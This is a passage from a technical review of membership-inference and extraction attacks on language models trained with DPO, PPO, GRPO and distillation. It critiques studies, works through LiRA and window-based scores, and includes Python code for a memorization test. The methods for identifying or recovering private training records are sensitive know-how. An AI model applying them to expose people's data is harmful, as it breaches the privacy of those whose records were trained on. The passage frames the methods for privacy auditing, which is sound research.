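The proof sets β to zero, which removes the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. In DPO, β multiplies everything inside the sigmoid, so at β = 0 the loss is 0.693 for every policy and there is nothing to learn. The simplified method in the proof therefore differs from the DPO used in practice and in the experiments, which set β = 0.4.

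The best possible attack compares the loss on each record with a threshold for that record, because some text is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it. The proof that DPO leaks at least as much as PPO, however, assumes one threshold for all records. It also assumes that both methods find the exact optimum of their objectives.

**Independent losses.** A more general theorem does not require a constant threshold, but it assumes that the losses on different records are independent. These losses all depend on the same model weights, so a change to the weights that helps with one medical question will usually affect the losses on others.

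Even with its assumptions granted, the general theorem cannot show that anything leaks. It gives a lower limit on an attacker's score $s$, where $s=0$ corresponds to a 50% chance of membership:

$$s\;\ge\;\log p-\frac{\ell}{T}.$$

Here $p$ is a probability, $\ell$ is the non-negative loss on the record, and $T$ is a positive constant, so neither $\log p$ nor $-\ell/T$ can be above zero. The theorem therefore never guarantees more than a 50% chance of membership, which is the chance the attacker assumed at the start.

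Feng and colleagues also conclude from this theorem that smaller datasets carry more risk. That may well be true, but the formula gives little support for it. With $n$ records, $p=1-(1-1/(n\alpha))^n$, where α decreases as the model overfits more. At α = 0.5, $p$ falls only from 0.867 with a hundred records to 0.865 with a million.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

The case against DPO therefore rests on the measurements, which did not isolate the effect of the algorithm. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was $5\times10^{-4}$ for DPO and $5.4\times10^{-5}$ for PPO, about nine times lower. Equal rates would not have made the comparison fair either, because the same rate can have different effects in the two methods. A better comparison would attack the two policies after tuning both methods until the policies had moved equally far from the reference model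 or were equally good on new prompts.

Feng and colleagues stored the weights at four-bit precision and trained only LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to a frozen model. They expected this to keep the policy close to the reference model. Training all the weights could allow more memorization, in which case their figures would understate the risk.

The attacker's reference model doesn't have to be an exact match. When Feng and colleagues attacked the seven-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA on Stack Exchange and used the three-billion-parameter version as the reference, the pair AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.88. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes an attack on ordinary fine-tuned models that doesn't require training a model. It imitates the effect of fine-tuning by putting similar public text, or altered copies of the record, into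 the prompt.

Feng and colleagues measured leakage only with AUROC, so their results don't show how many members the test finds at a low false positive rate. Their low AUROCs are also hard to interpret because none is below 0.50, even though dozens for PPO barely exceed it. If PPO left no trace, about half of those should have fallen below 0.50 by chance. This could be because they reported whichever direction of each test worked better, in which case an AUROC of 0.52 may mean no detectable leakage.

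Another possible problem is that the members and non-members came from different parts of the dataset. If those parts differed in topic or date, a test could separate them without detecting membership. A large difference seems unlikely, because the low-loss test on Mistral-7B after PPO gave only 0.51 for chosen answers and 0.52 for rejected ones. But the 0.61 for rejected answers after SFT is strange, since SFT trained only on chosen answers.

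Overlap between the training and evaluation data might explain some of this. According to the dataset's description, Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, its makers took up to ten pairs per question and then shuffled the whole dataset. The same answer can therefore win in one pair and lose in another. If the makers separated the evaluation data after shuffling, a "non-member" pair could share its question and one of its answers with a training pair, which would make members harder to recognize.

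Two newer experiments avoid some of these problems. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) tests PREMIA on models trained with DPO on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that people wrote and rated. The learning rates were at most $10^{-5}$, a fiftieth of Feng and colleagues' rate. The AUROC was 0.74 for Qwen-3-4B, 0.70 for Llama-3-8B and 0.65 for Gemma-2-2B. Models trained on synthetic pairs scored between 0.50 and 0.51 on the same test, which is good evidence that the higher scores were not simply due to a difference in kind between members and non-members. Gao and Yang describe sampling 1,000 held-out pairs but give the size of the held-out set as 712, so they may have used some pairs twice.

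Yang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on pairs sampled from a pool of 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs, for only 100 steps and at a hundredth of Feng and colleagues' learning rate. The sampled pairs were the members, and the rest of the pool were the non-members. Yang and colleagues' log-ratio score reached an AUROC of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across three runs.

That policy had learned little about people's preferences. It gave the chosen response the higher probability in 61% of new helpfulness pairs and only 44% of new harmlessness pairs. A policy can therefore reveal its training pairs while it is still poor at predicting choices. However, each run had at most 100 members and 100 non-members, so the experiment could not measure a false positive rate below 1%.

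Yang and colleagues also show how an average can make a model look safer than it is. They added 1,076 synthetic pairs, in which the chosen response withheld an invented private identifier and the rejected one revealed it. The overall AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.60. But when they tested the real pairs separately, the AUROC was 0.81 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, no lower than before. The overall figure fell because the AUROC for the synthetic pairs was 0.49. Each group had only 17 to 55 members, so the exact values are uncertain. Anyone judging a developer's privacy claim should still ask for separate results on the sensitive records.

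### LiRA: a separate threshold for every pair

Some pairs get a high PREMIA score from almost any competent policy, for example if one answer is helpful and the other is gibberish. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) accounts for this by estimating each record's score with and without that record in the training data.

The attacker trains many shadow models to imitate the target model, each on a different random half of a pool of records, so every record is in the training data of about half the models. For each record, the attacker collects the scores from the models trained on it and from those that were not, and fits a bell curve to each group of scores. The attacker then computes the target model's score for the record and divides that score's likelihood under the "trained" curve by its likelihood under the "not trained" curve.

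Applied to the lithium pair, the score could be the gap between the two log-ratios, which is 8. Suppose the shadow models that trained on the pair have an average gap of 8, the others have an average gap of 5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 2. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{e^{-(8-8)^2/8}}{e^{-(8-5)^2/8}}=e^{9/8}=3.1,$$

so the observed gap is about three times as likely if the pair was in the training data. For the gibberish pair, suppose the averages are 12 and 11.5, and the target model's gap is 12. The likelihood ratio is only 1.03. A fixed threshold would rank the gibberish pair as the more likely member, while LiRA correctly treats it as almost no evidence.

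The attack takes a lot of compute because it requires training many shadow models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that more shadow models helped up to about 128, but going from 128 to 256 improved the AUROC by only 0.2%. A developer who audits preference training can avoid repeating pretraining by starting every shadow model from the same SFT model, provided that model has not already trained on the records. One set of shadow models can then test every pair in the pool. The developer should divide the pool by person rather than by pair. Otherwise, a shadow model meant to exclude the woman's data may have trained on her other conversations.

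*Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks*, on the ICLR 2026 website, introduces LiRA-J, a version of LiRA for preference data. The abstract reports that tests across several datasets, model families and post-training methods revealed privacy risks. It gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how much LiRA-J improves on PREMIA or whether PPO still looks safe under the stronger attack.

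*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that earlier work had overstated LiRA's effectiveness. LiRA lost much of its advantage when developers took standard steps against overfitting. Its precision, the share of flagged records that are members, also fell substantially when few of the candidates were members. The scores still ranked records usefully, but the few records at the very top changed from run to run. A developer can therefore use LiRA to decide which kinds of records need protection, but a single run is weak evidence about any one person.

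### Why pretraining data is harder to detect

Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a very large corpus. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters on web text. When they trained the models on each text once, the highest AUROC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The billion-parameter model scored 0.553.

Preference pairs are easier to detect partly because models are trained on them repeatedly. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model for two passes on half of the data instead of one pass on all of it, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Feng and colleagues trained their models on each chosen answer for two passes of SFT and then on the whole pair for three passes of DPO.

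A preference dataset is also far smaller than a pretraining corpus, so each record has more influence on the trained model. Pretraining corpora contain so much text on most subjects that a model behaves similarly on members and non-members. And because pretraining starts from random weights, the attacker has no useful earlier model to compare with.

Training order may also matter. Hayes and colleagues found that texts were usually more exposed if the model saw them later in training, and preference data comes near the end. But they observed this within single pretraining runs and didn't test whether it holds across training stages.

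Some older studies reported attacks on pretraining data with AUROCs of around 0.8. As Hayes and colleagues explain, those studies used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and newer texts as non-members. The attacks could therefore succeed by detecting a text's age. In controlled comparisons, similar attacks often did little better than guessing.

### Records used in supervised fine-tuning

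If a developer uses the preferred answer from a pair as a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) example, an attacker can test whether that answer was in the training set without knowing the rejected one. The attacker usually compares the answer's average loss per token before and after fine-tuning. A large drop suggests that the answer was in the training set.

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du et al., 2026) found that a few tokens can distort this average. After a model was fine-tuned on educational text, its loss fell by 0.393 per token on training texts and 0.331 on new texts, a small difference. The largest drops were on words typical of the subject, and these appeared about as often in new texts as in training texts. For example, if a clinic fine-tunes a model on psychiatric conversations, the model will get better at predicting "lithium"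 in new conversations as well as in the ones it was trained on.

Members were easiest to distinguish from non-members on tokens that the model predicted less well after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the probability of some words as it raises the probability of the subject's vocabulary, and that it lowers the probability less for words in texts the model trained on. The resulting differences between members and non-members are small but frequent.

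Their attack, Window-Based Comparison, looks for these small differences by sliding a short window along the text and checking whether the total loss inside it is lower in the fine-tuned model. Each window counts as a yes or no, regardless of the size of the difference. The score is the share of yes windows, averaged over window lengths from 2 to 40 tokens.

A small invented example uses two texts of six tokens and windows of two. The numbers are the drops in loss after fine-tuning:

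| Text | Drop in loss for each token | Average drop | Windows with a lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.2, 0.2, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.12 | 5 of 5 |
| Non-member | −0.1, −0.1, −0.2, 3.0, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.38 | 2 of 5 |

The average points to the wrong text because of one large drop, perhaps on the word "lithium". Counting windows points to the right one.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on eleven datasets, each with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members of at least 512 tokens. The average AUROC was 0.839, against 0.754 for the best of thirteen earlier attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found 14.6% of members, against 5.2% for the best earlier attack. If half the candidates are members, about 94% of the texts it flags at that rate are members, but if one candidate in a hundred is a member, the figure falls to about 13%.

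The attacker needs the loss on every token, which anyone with the weights can compute and some APIs make available. Short answers give the attack fewer windows to count, so it may do worse on a typical chat reply than on these long texts. Chen and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning rather than DPO. An auditor could apply the same window count to the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair, but would first have to check that it works on pairs known to be in the training set.

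These attacks all score a text that the attacker already has and the model may have trained on. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model trains on responses it generates itself, so *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) instead compares the model's rewards and behaviour on a prompt before and after training.

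## Testing for training prompts after reinforcement learning

After PPO, Feng and colleagues' pair test reached an AUROC of only 0.52. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning leaks nothing, because the test measures the probability of stored answers, and during PPO the policy trains only on answers it writes itself. An auditor who finds nothing unusual in the probabilities of answers A and B therefore learns little about whether the policy trained on the lithium question.

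Tests at this stage check whether a given prompt was used in training. Much of the evidence on how to test for this comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each response, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one. RLVR uses no human preferences, but the policy trains on its own responses, as it does in RLHF.

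### Comparing behaviour before and after training

In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. The algorithm turns each response's reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct response earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt has almost no effect on the policy.

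A training prompt can therefore leave two traces. The policy may answer it correctly more often, and the probabilities of its responses may move away from those of the model before reinforcement learning. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* introduces a test called DIBA that measures both. The auditor samples eight responses from each of the two models and computes:

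- the share of correct responses from each model;
- how far the policy's token probabilities on its own responses have moved from the earlier model's, as an estimate of the KL divergence;
- how much more probable those responses are under the policy than under the earlier model, with and without an adjustment for repetitive text.

A classifier combines these measurements into one score, and it must be trained on prompts whose membership the auditor already knows. A developer auditing its own model has such prompts, but an outsider would need to train a stand-in model on similar data. A classifier fitted to one training algorithm worked much less reliably on models trained with another.

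The main experiments used Qwen-2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters and took both members and non-members from the test split of one collection of competition maths problems. DAPO, the second algorithm in the table, is a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and skips prompts on which the responses are all correct or all incorrect.

| Training | AUROC of DIBA | TPR at 0.1% FPR | AUROC of the best of 13 likelihood-based tests |
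|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 0.713 | 7.3% | 0.588 |
| GRPO, 7B | 0.749 | 8.4% | 0.598 |
| DAPO, 3B | 0.835 | 15.4% | 0.606 |
| DAPO, 7B | 0.819 | 10.7% | 0.645 |

The true positive rates are less precise than they look, because with only 508 prompts in total, a false positive rate of 0.1% allows no false positives.

Detection also depended heavily on how often the models solved the problem. On problems that both models always solved, DIBA's AUROC was 0.49 to 0.55, which is close to guessing. On problems that neither ever solved it was 0.53 to 0.69, and on the rest it was 0.77 to 0.94. Failing to detect an easy prompt is therefore almost no evidence that the developer left it out of training. Easy prompts also caused most of the false alarms, because the policy often improved on them without having trained on them.

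The models in the table were trained for 60 passes over their prompts, and DIBA performed near chance early in training. But leakage doesn't require that much repetition. On instruction-following and tool-use tasks, the AUROC was about 0.7 after only two passes.

A stronger KL penalty also offered little protection. Raising it a hundredfold under GRPO lowered the AUROC only from 0.749 to 0.729 for the larger model. For the smaller model, the AUROC fell from 0.712 to 0.649, but the average reward also fell from 0.648 to 0.526, which erased about half of the gain from training.

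### Why the loss on a stored solution misses this

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found almost no trace of membership when they looked at stored solutions. They trained Qwen2-7B with GRPO on 640 maths prompts, of which 64 were the members under test, and held out another 64 as non-members. They chose problems that the model solved only some of the time, so that training would have something to reinforce. For comparison, they ran SFT on the reference solutions, matching the number of times the model trained on each problem.

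After two passes of SFT, the loss on the reference solutions was 0.16 nats (natural-log units) lower for members than for non-members, and a simple loss test had an AUROC of 0.908. After the same exposure to GRPO, the gap was below 0.01 nats and the AUROC was 0.494. GRPO raised the loss considerably, by 0.56 nats, but by the same amount for members and non-members.

The model's success rate did differ between the groups. Before training, it solved member problems 14.1% of the time and non-member problems 13.2% of the time. After training, it solved member problems 17.0% of the time and non-member problems only 8.8% of the time, so the gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points. With 64 problems in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the final gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points. This difference between averages doesn't show how reliably anyone could identify a single training prompt.

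An invented example shows how both studies can be right. Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The stored solution pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, while the model usually applies a formula. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is 5,050, so training makes correct responses that use the formula more likely. The stored solution can become less likely, and so can similar solutions to problems that were never in the training set. The loss on the stored solution then doesn't indicate whether the problem was in the training set, but the number of correct answers might.

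The DIBA experiments support Dai and colleagues' finding. Likelihood-based tests on the stored solutions had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.59, while DIBA reached 0.71 to 0.83 on the same models. The loss-gap result is good evidence that RLVR doesn't make a model memorize solutions it never trained on, but it isn't evidence that the training prompts can't be detected.

### Tests without the earlier model

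DIBA needs token probabilities and the model from before reinforcement learning. When the auditor had only text and estimated the probabilities with a stand-in model, DIBA found fewer than 1% of training prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1% after GRPO.

Reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied, especially on prompts it trained on, and other tests rely on this effect. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, sample 32 responses to a prompt and count the edits needed to turn each response into its closest match among the others. They average the ten smallest counts, and a low average suggests that the prompt was in the training set. The test requires only the model's text output.

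The AUROC averaged 0.70 over eight models, one of which was trained with PPO and scored 0.75. For the four public models, the members came from the models' training data and the non-members from other maths collections, so the test may partly have measured differences in difficulty or style. For the other four models, both groups were logic puzzles of the same type, and the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.80.

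The test worked almost as well on paraphrased prompts, with an AUROC of 0.71 instead of 0.72, so an attacker may not need a prompt's exact wording. But this experiment used one of the public models, so the result could also reflect a difference between the collections, which paraphrasing would not remove.

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for training prompts by asking the model for an answer, then for a different solution to the same problem, and comparing how uncertain the model was at each token of the two responses. If these uncertainty patterns are very similar, the model may be stuck on a line of reasoning that training rewarded. The average AUROC was 0.70 on one model, 0.64 on another, and 0.61 on a smaller model trained with PPO. The auditor needs some token probabilities, though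 the top three at each position were nearly enough.

An auditor with access to the weights can also examine the model's internal activations. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak et al., 2026) reached an AUROC of up to 0.80 this way, but with only 30 members and 30 non-members per model, again from different collections.

### Students trained on their own responses

The strongest results come from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of a teacher model. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, studied a version in which the teacher also receives a reference answer that the student never gets. A hospital might give confidential clinical notes only to the teacher, expecting that the student won't learn them.

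The Leaky attack uses eight shadow models trained the same way as the student but without the records under test. The attacker, who already has the prompt and the reference answer, samples eight responses from the student. For each token, the attacker subtracts the highest log-probability given by any shadow model from the student's log-probability. The score is the average of these differences over all tokens, with negative differences scaled to 4% of their size.

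For example, suppose the student gives one token a probability of 0.6 and the highest probability from any shadow model is 0.3. The gap is $\log 2=0.69$. On the next token the student gives 0.2 and the highest shadow probability is 0.4, so the gap is −0.69 and counts as −0.03. The average is 0.33. Negative gaps get little weight because the highest of eight shadow probabilities will usually exceed the student's by chance. In one maths model, the student's probability was higher on only 7% of tokens.

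Lu and colleagues attacked fifteen students trained on maths, medical questions or code:

| Test | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the reference answer | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.2% to 1.8% |
| DIBA | 0.47 to 0.62 | 0.6% to 3.9% |
| Leaky, with token probabilities | 0.83 to 0.97 | 21% to 74% |
| Leaky, with text only | 0.66 to 0.85 | 8% to 41% |

Across the students, Leaky with token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.875 and found an average of 46.5% of members. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, about a third of the records it flags at that detection rate are members.

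When Lu and colleagues compared the student's probabilities on fresh responses with those of the model it started from, the average AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. Comparing them with the average of the shadow models instead raised it to 0.80. As in LiRA, the shadow models show how much change to expect without the record in question. DIBA compares the student only with its starting point, which may be one reason it did poorly here.

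In the text-only version, the attacker gives the student the beginning of a sampled response and checks whether the student's next token matches the one in the sample. This took about 4,000 to 8,000 queries per record. It works only if the interface lets users supply the start of a response. Hiding token probabilities makes the attack weaker and means it needs more queries, but doesn't stop it.

Training only LoRA adapters reduced leakage, lowering the AUROC across three students from 0.85–0.97 to 0.65–0.79. Feng and colleagues also used LoRA for PPO, so their near-chance results may understate the risk.

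### What carries over to RLHF

These figures all come from tasks with reference answers or automatic checks. But the training objective in the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF doesn't use stored responses either, so we can conclude without another experiment that a near-chance score on stored responses can't show that the prompts are safe.

RLHF probably leaves some trace of its prompts, since it reinforces particular responses to each one. Zhang, Yue and colleagues cite several studies in which RLHF made a model's responses less varied. But a membership test could use this effect only if variety fell more on training prompts than on similar new ones.

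The size of the trace needs to be tested directly, and there are reasons to expect both more and less leakage than in RLVR. A maths problem stops affecting the policy once every response is correct, but a reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. Under GRPO, two responses with scores of 4.1 and 4.2 get advantages of −1 and 1 if they are the whole group, just as a wrong and a right answer would. An RLHF prompt could therefore keep changing the policy for longer. PPO doesn't rescale scores within each prompt's group, so small differences may matter less.

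Results from on-policy distillation probably overstate the risk for RLHF. A teacher that has the reference answer guides every token, while a reward model usually gives one score for a whole response and has no reference answer that could leak. Lu and colleagues' AUROC of 0.875 is therefore a poor estimate for an RLHF policy, though their method of comparing fresh responses with shadow models could be used to test one.

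DIBA would need more adaptation, because no program can check whether people prefer a given answer about lithium. A developer could use the reward model's scores in place of correctness. An outsider without the reward model would have to use the changes in probability, which can be measured without a checker.

A developer can test directly for training prompts by randomly holding back some people's prompts from the reinforcement learning stage. The held-back prompts must have had the same exposure as the others during SFT and reward modelling, or the test will pick up traces of those stages. For every prompt, the developer then samples several responses from the policy, the reference model and, ideally, shadow models trained on other people's prompts.

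The distinction between prompts and preferences also matters for protection. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) applies the privacy guarantee to the policy's training updates, because in RLVR the prompts are the private data. An RLHF developer with private prompts has the same problem, because training the reward model privately doesn't protect the prompts later used to train the policy.

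## Testing whether training text can be extracted

A membership test checks a record the tester already has. In an extraction test, the tester tries to get the model to write a training record, either by giving it the record's opening words or by giving it none of the text. In published experiments, SFT makes a model far more likely than RLHF does to reproduce its training text. Training directly on preference data can be as risky as SFT, though the only study that measured this got very different results on two kinds of text.

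### Completing the beginning of a record

The usual test splits a training record in two. The tester gives the model the first part (the prefix) and compares its continuation with the second part (the target). *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter et al., 2024) used this test to make the first measurements of memorization at each stage of RLHF. The model picked the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding), so each prefix gave a single continuation.

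A continuation counted as a match if its edit distance from the target was at most 0.1. Edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, here divided by the length of the longer text. For example, if the target is "found out I am pregnant. What are my options?", which has 45 characters, and the model writes "found out I'm pregnant. What are my options?", the two texts are two edits apart. The distance is 2/45, or about 0.04, so the continuation is a match.

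A model may also reproduce the target and then keep writing. In one of Pappu and colleagues' examples, the first line of the output was identical to the target, but the lines after it raised the distance to 0.82. They therefore compare the target with every equally long stretch of the output and keep the smallest distance, which is 0 here.

A match doesn't prove memorization, because some text is easy to guess. Any competent coding model will complete `range(10` with a closing bracket. The test therefore also needs a control model that never trained on the example. If the trained model produces the target and the control doesn't, researchers call the example counterfactually memorized. In Python:

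```python
from rapidfuzz.distance import Levenshtein

def distance(target, output):
    n = len(target)
    starts = range(max(1, len(output) - n + 1))
    return min(Levenshtein.distance(target, output[i:i+n])
               for i in starts) / n

def memorized(prefix, target, model, control, cutoff=0.1):
    return (distance(target, model(prefix)) <= cutoff
            and distance(target, control(prefix)) > cutoff)
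```

Here `model` and `control` are functions that return a greedy continuation. Pappu and colleagues also left out targets that were shorter than ten tokens or closely resembled text in the prompt.

Ideally, the control would have the same training data as the model except for the record being tested. That would require a new control for every record, so Pappu and colleagues used a single control that had trained on none of the test examples. This saves a lot of compute, but the control also lacks whatever the examples have in common. Several of the examples in their paper use a library called `legitimate_crypto`. After training on thousands of such programs, a model might correctly complete one it had never seen, while the control would fail. The test would wrongly count this as memorization. Running the same test on held-out programs of the same kind would show how often this happens.

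Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* why extraction tests need held-out text, which the model was not trained on. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, 50-token prefixes from Wikipedia. The model correctly wrote the next ten tokens for 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of passages dated after that data ended. Predictable wording could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorization.

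### The first measurements, stage by stage

Pappu and colleagues tested extraction on Python programs about cryptography that a large Gemini model had written. In about 3,500 of them, the target was a random line of code. In another 1,489, they replaced a file path with one of 100 invented paths that looked private, such as `/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX`. Each invented path appeared in about 15 programs.

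| How the developer used the programs | Lines of code memorized | Private-looking paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model training, then reinforcement learning on the prompts, Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The rate for the reward model was low even though its scores for good and bad examples showed that it had learned them well. The policy receives only scores for its own responses, so a high score can reinforce a private file path only if the policy happens to write that path first.

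Like DPO, IPO (identity preference optimization) trains the policy directly on preference data, but it uses a squared loss that aims for a fixed gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. It led to about as much memorization of lines of code as SFT did. This fits the PREMIA results, in which DPO also left clearer traces of its training pairs than PPO did. The comparison with RLHF is not exact, because IPO was tested on Gemma models and RLHF on Gemini Nano-1. But a twentyfold difference is consistent with the main cause being whether the policy trains on the text itself.

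SFT made the model reproduce half of the file paths, however, while IPO made it reproduce almost none. One possible reason is that IPO can reduce its loss by making the rejected path less likely, without making the chosen path the model's first choice. A greedy test would then find nothing. But this doesn't explain why the model memorized so many lines of code under IPO. Because results can differ this much between file paths and code, a low rate on one kind of text doesn't reliably predict the rate on another. An auditor of a DPO model should run the test on the kind of text that needs protection.

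Pappu and colleagues also tested prompts used only in reinforcement learning. They gave the policy 50 tokens of a prompt and compared its output with the next 50. After 70 passes over the data, the policy had memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts. The rate for the larger Gemini Pro was below 1% on two code datasets and one dataset of ordinary instructions. Membership tests can often detect prompts from this stage, so an attacker may be able to confirm that a prompt was in the training data even if they can't extract it.

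A test on stored prompts can miss private facts that the policy repeats in its own answers. If the policy answers the woman by writing "Since you take lithium and are pregnant", reinforcement learning may train it on those words. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that models remember what they write during reinforcement learning. They collected false statements from responses that had earned a reward, then tested the models on those statements with multiple-choice questions. After training, the models picked these statements 4.83 percentage points more often, compared with an increase of 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. Choosing a statement from a list is much easier than writing it unprompted, so this result shows a possible route for leakage but doesn't measure how often private text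 could be extracted.

### How the KL penalty affects old and new memorization

If a model has memorized private text during SFT, a strong KL penalty in reinforcement learning helps preserve that memorization. A weak penalty lets the policy move away from what it memorized earlier, but also lets it memorize more of its new training prompts.

Pappu and colleagues measured both effects. After SFT, one model reproduced the private-looking paths in 54.8% of completions. Reinforcement learning on other data left that rate unchanged with a strong penalty (β = 0.5), and lowered it to 46.8% at β = 0.1 and 12.6% at β = 0.005. For lines of code, the penalty made little difference. Of 319 examples that the model had memorized during SFT, 43% to 47% stayed memorized at each of the three settings. They write in the abstract that memorized examples survive in the majority of cases, but for lines of code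 slightly under half did.

New memorization showed the opposite trend. The policy memorized the most reinforcement learning prompts at β = 0.005, which produced the rate just under 0.5%. At the same β, raising the learning rate tenfold nearly doubled memorization after 14 passes.

A developer therefore can't rely on this setting to protect both kinds of data. Weakening the penalty can also ruin the model. In one run at β = 0.005, the policy learned to answer every prompt with the single character "#", probably because the reward model favoured code comments. Since old memorization was far more common than new memorization in these experiments, keeping private text out of SFT, or protecting it there, makes more sense than hoping reinforcement learning will remove it.

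The extraction rate may also fall because the model has become less likely to write the text, even though its weights still encode it. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, studied email addresses that models had learned in pretraining but rarely produced. They trained the models on factual questions that contained no addresses, without a KL penalty. DeepSeek-V3.1 could then produce 74 of 200 real addresses from the US company Enron, up from 31. It produced none of 100 invented addresses.

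These figures come from the checkpoint with the best results, and the invented addresses may have been harder to guess because they contained numbers. But the rise is large enough to suggest that reinforcement learning can also make text memorized earlier in training easier to extract. The result may differ from the file-path one because this training rewarded recalling obscure facts, which is closer to recalling an address than writing code is. An auditor should test the final model, because later training can make extraction easier or harder.

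### Extraction without a known beginning

Chat models receive each message inside a template, with special markers that show who is speaking. Developers usually introduce these markers only in post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted the model with only the markers that open a user's turn, and no part of any record. Given this prompt, a model will write a question and often an answer, and these tend to resemble its post-training data. Anyone with a model's weights can do this. Closed services normally add the markers themselves, so the attack doesn't directly apply to them.

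In their main experiment, Barbero and colleagues generated a million texts with OLMo 2 13B and searched the model's 939,000 SFT examples for the closest match to each one. They compared texts by meaning, using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They scored each match by the similarity of the two lists, where 1 means identical, and treated a score of 0.95 or more as memorization. They chose this cutoff by reading examples.

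Memorization was common by this measure, but it was almost absent in a sample of 100,000 generations when measured by edit distance with the usual cutoff of 0.1. Barbero and colleagues estimate that comparing strings undercounts the extractable data by at least a factor of ten.

Part of that gap comes from how they compared the strings. In one case, the model wrote a question about a bank loan that matched one in the training data almost word for word, including the interest rate and the amount. The string similarity was only 43%, because the training example also had multiple-choice options and a worked solution. The sliding comparison in the code above would handle this kind of difference much better. It would not help with a real paraphrase, such as "I've just learned I'm expecting" for "I have just found out I am pregnant", which can reveal the same fact.

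The extracted data was also useful for training. Barbero and colleagues used about 930,000 generated examples to run SFT on the smaller OLMo 2 7B. On most of eight benchmarks, the resulting model scored close to or above one trained on the original data. It was worse at competition maths (17% against 21%) and at following instructions (50% against 66%). A similar experiment with reinforcement learning data also recovered most of the original performance. This is a concern for a company that spent heavily on a dataset, but it is little evidence of a privacy leak, because new examples of the same kind could be just as useful for training without copying anyone's record.

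Barbero and colleagues also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained from the base model Qwen 2.5 using PPO on public questions. Among 100,000 generations, they found some training questions word for word, including one that asked for the quotient of two polynomials. This is surprising because PPO trains the policy on its responses, not the questions.

The probability of many training questions also rose, in some cases from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. If a model writes a text with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, an attacker needs about $3/p$ attempts, so this increase would reduce the number of attempts from about 300 billion to 300,000.

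Neither result proves that reinforcement learning caused the model to memorize those questions. Qwen 2.5 may have seen public maths questions in pretraining, and reinforcement learning may have made all questions of that style more likely. One could test the first possibility by giving the base model the same opening text and counting how often it writes the same questions, and the second by checking whether similar questions from outside the training set also became more likely.

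OLMo 2's post-training also used 378,000 DPO pairs, but Barbero and colleagues looked for matches only in its SFT data and in the other model's reinforcement learning data, so their results give no extraction rate for preference pairs. Even if a generated text matched a response in one of those pairs, the match wouldn't reveal whether the person had chosen or rejected that response.

### Whether a similar text is a leak

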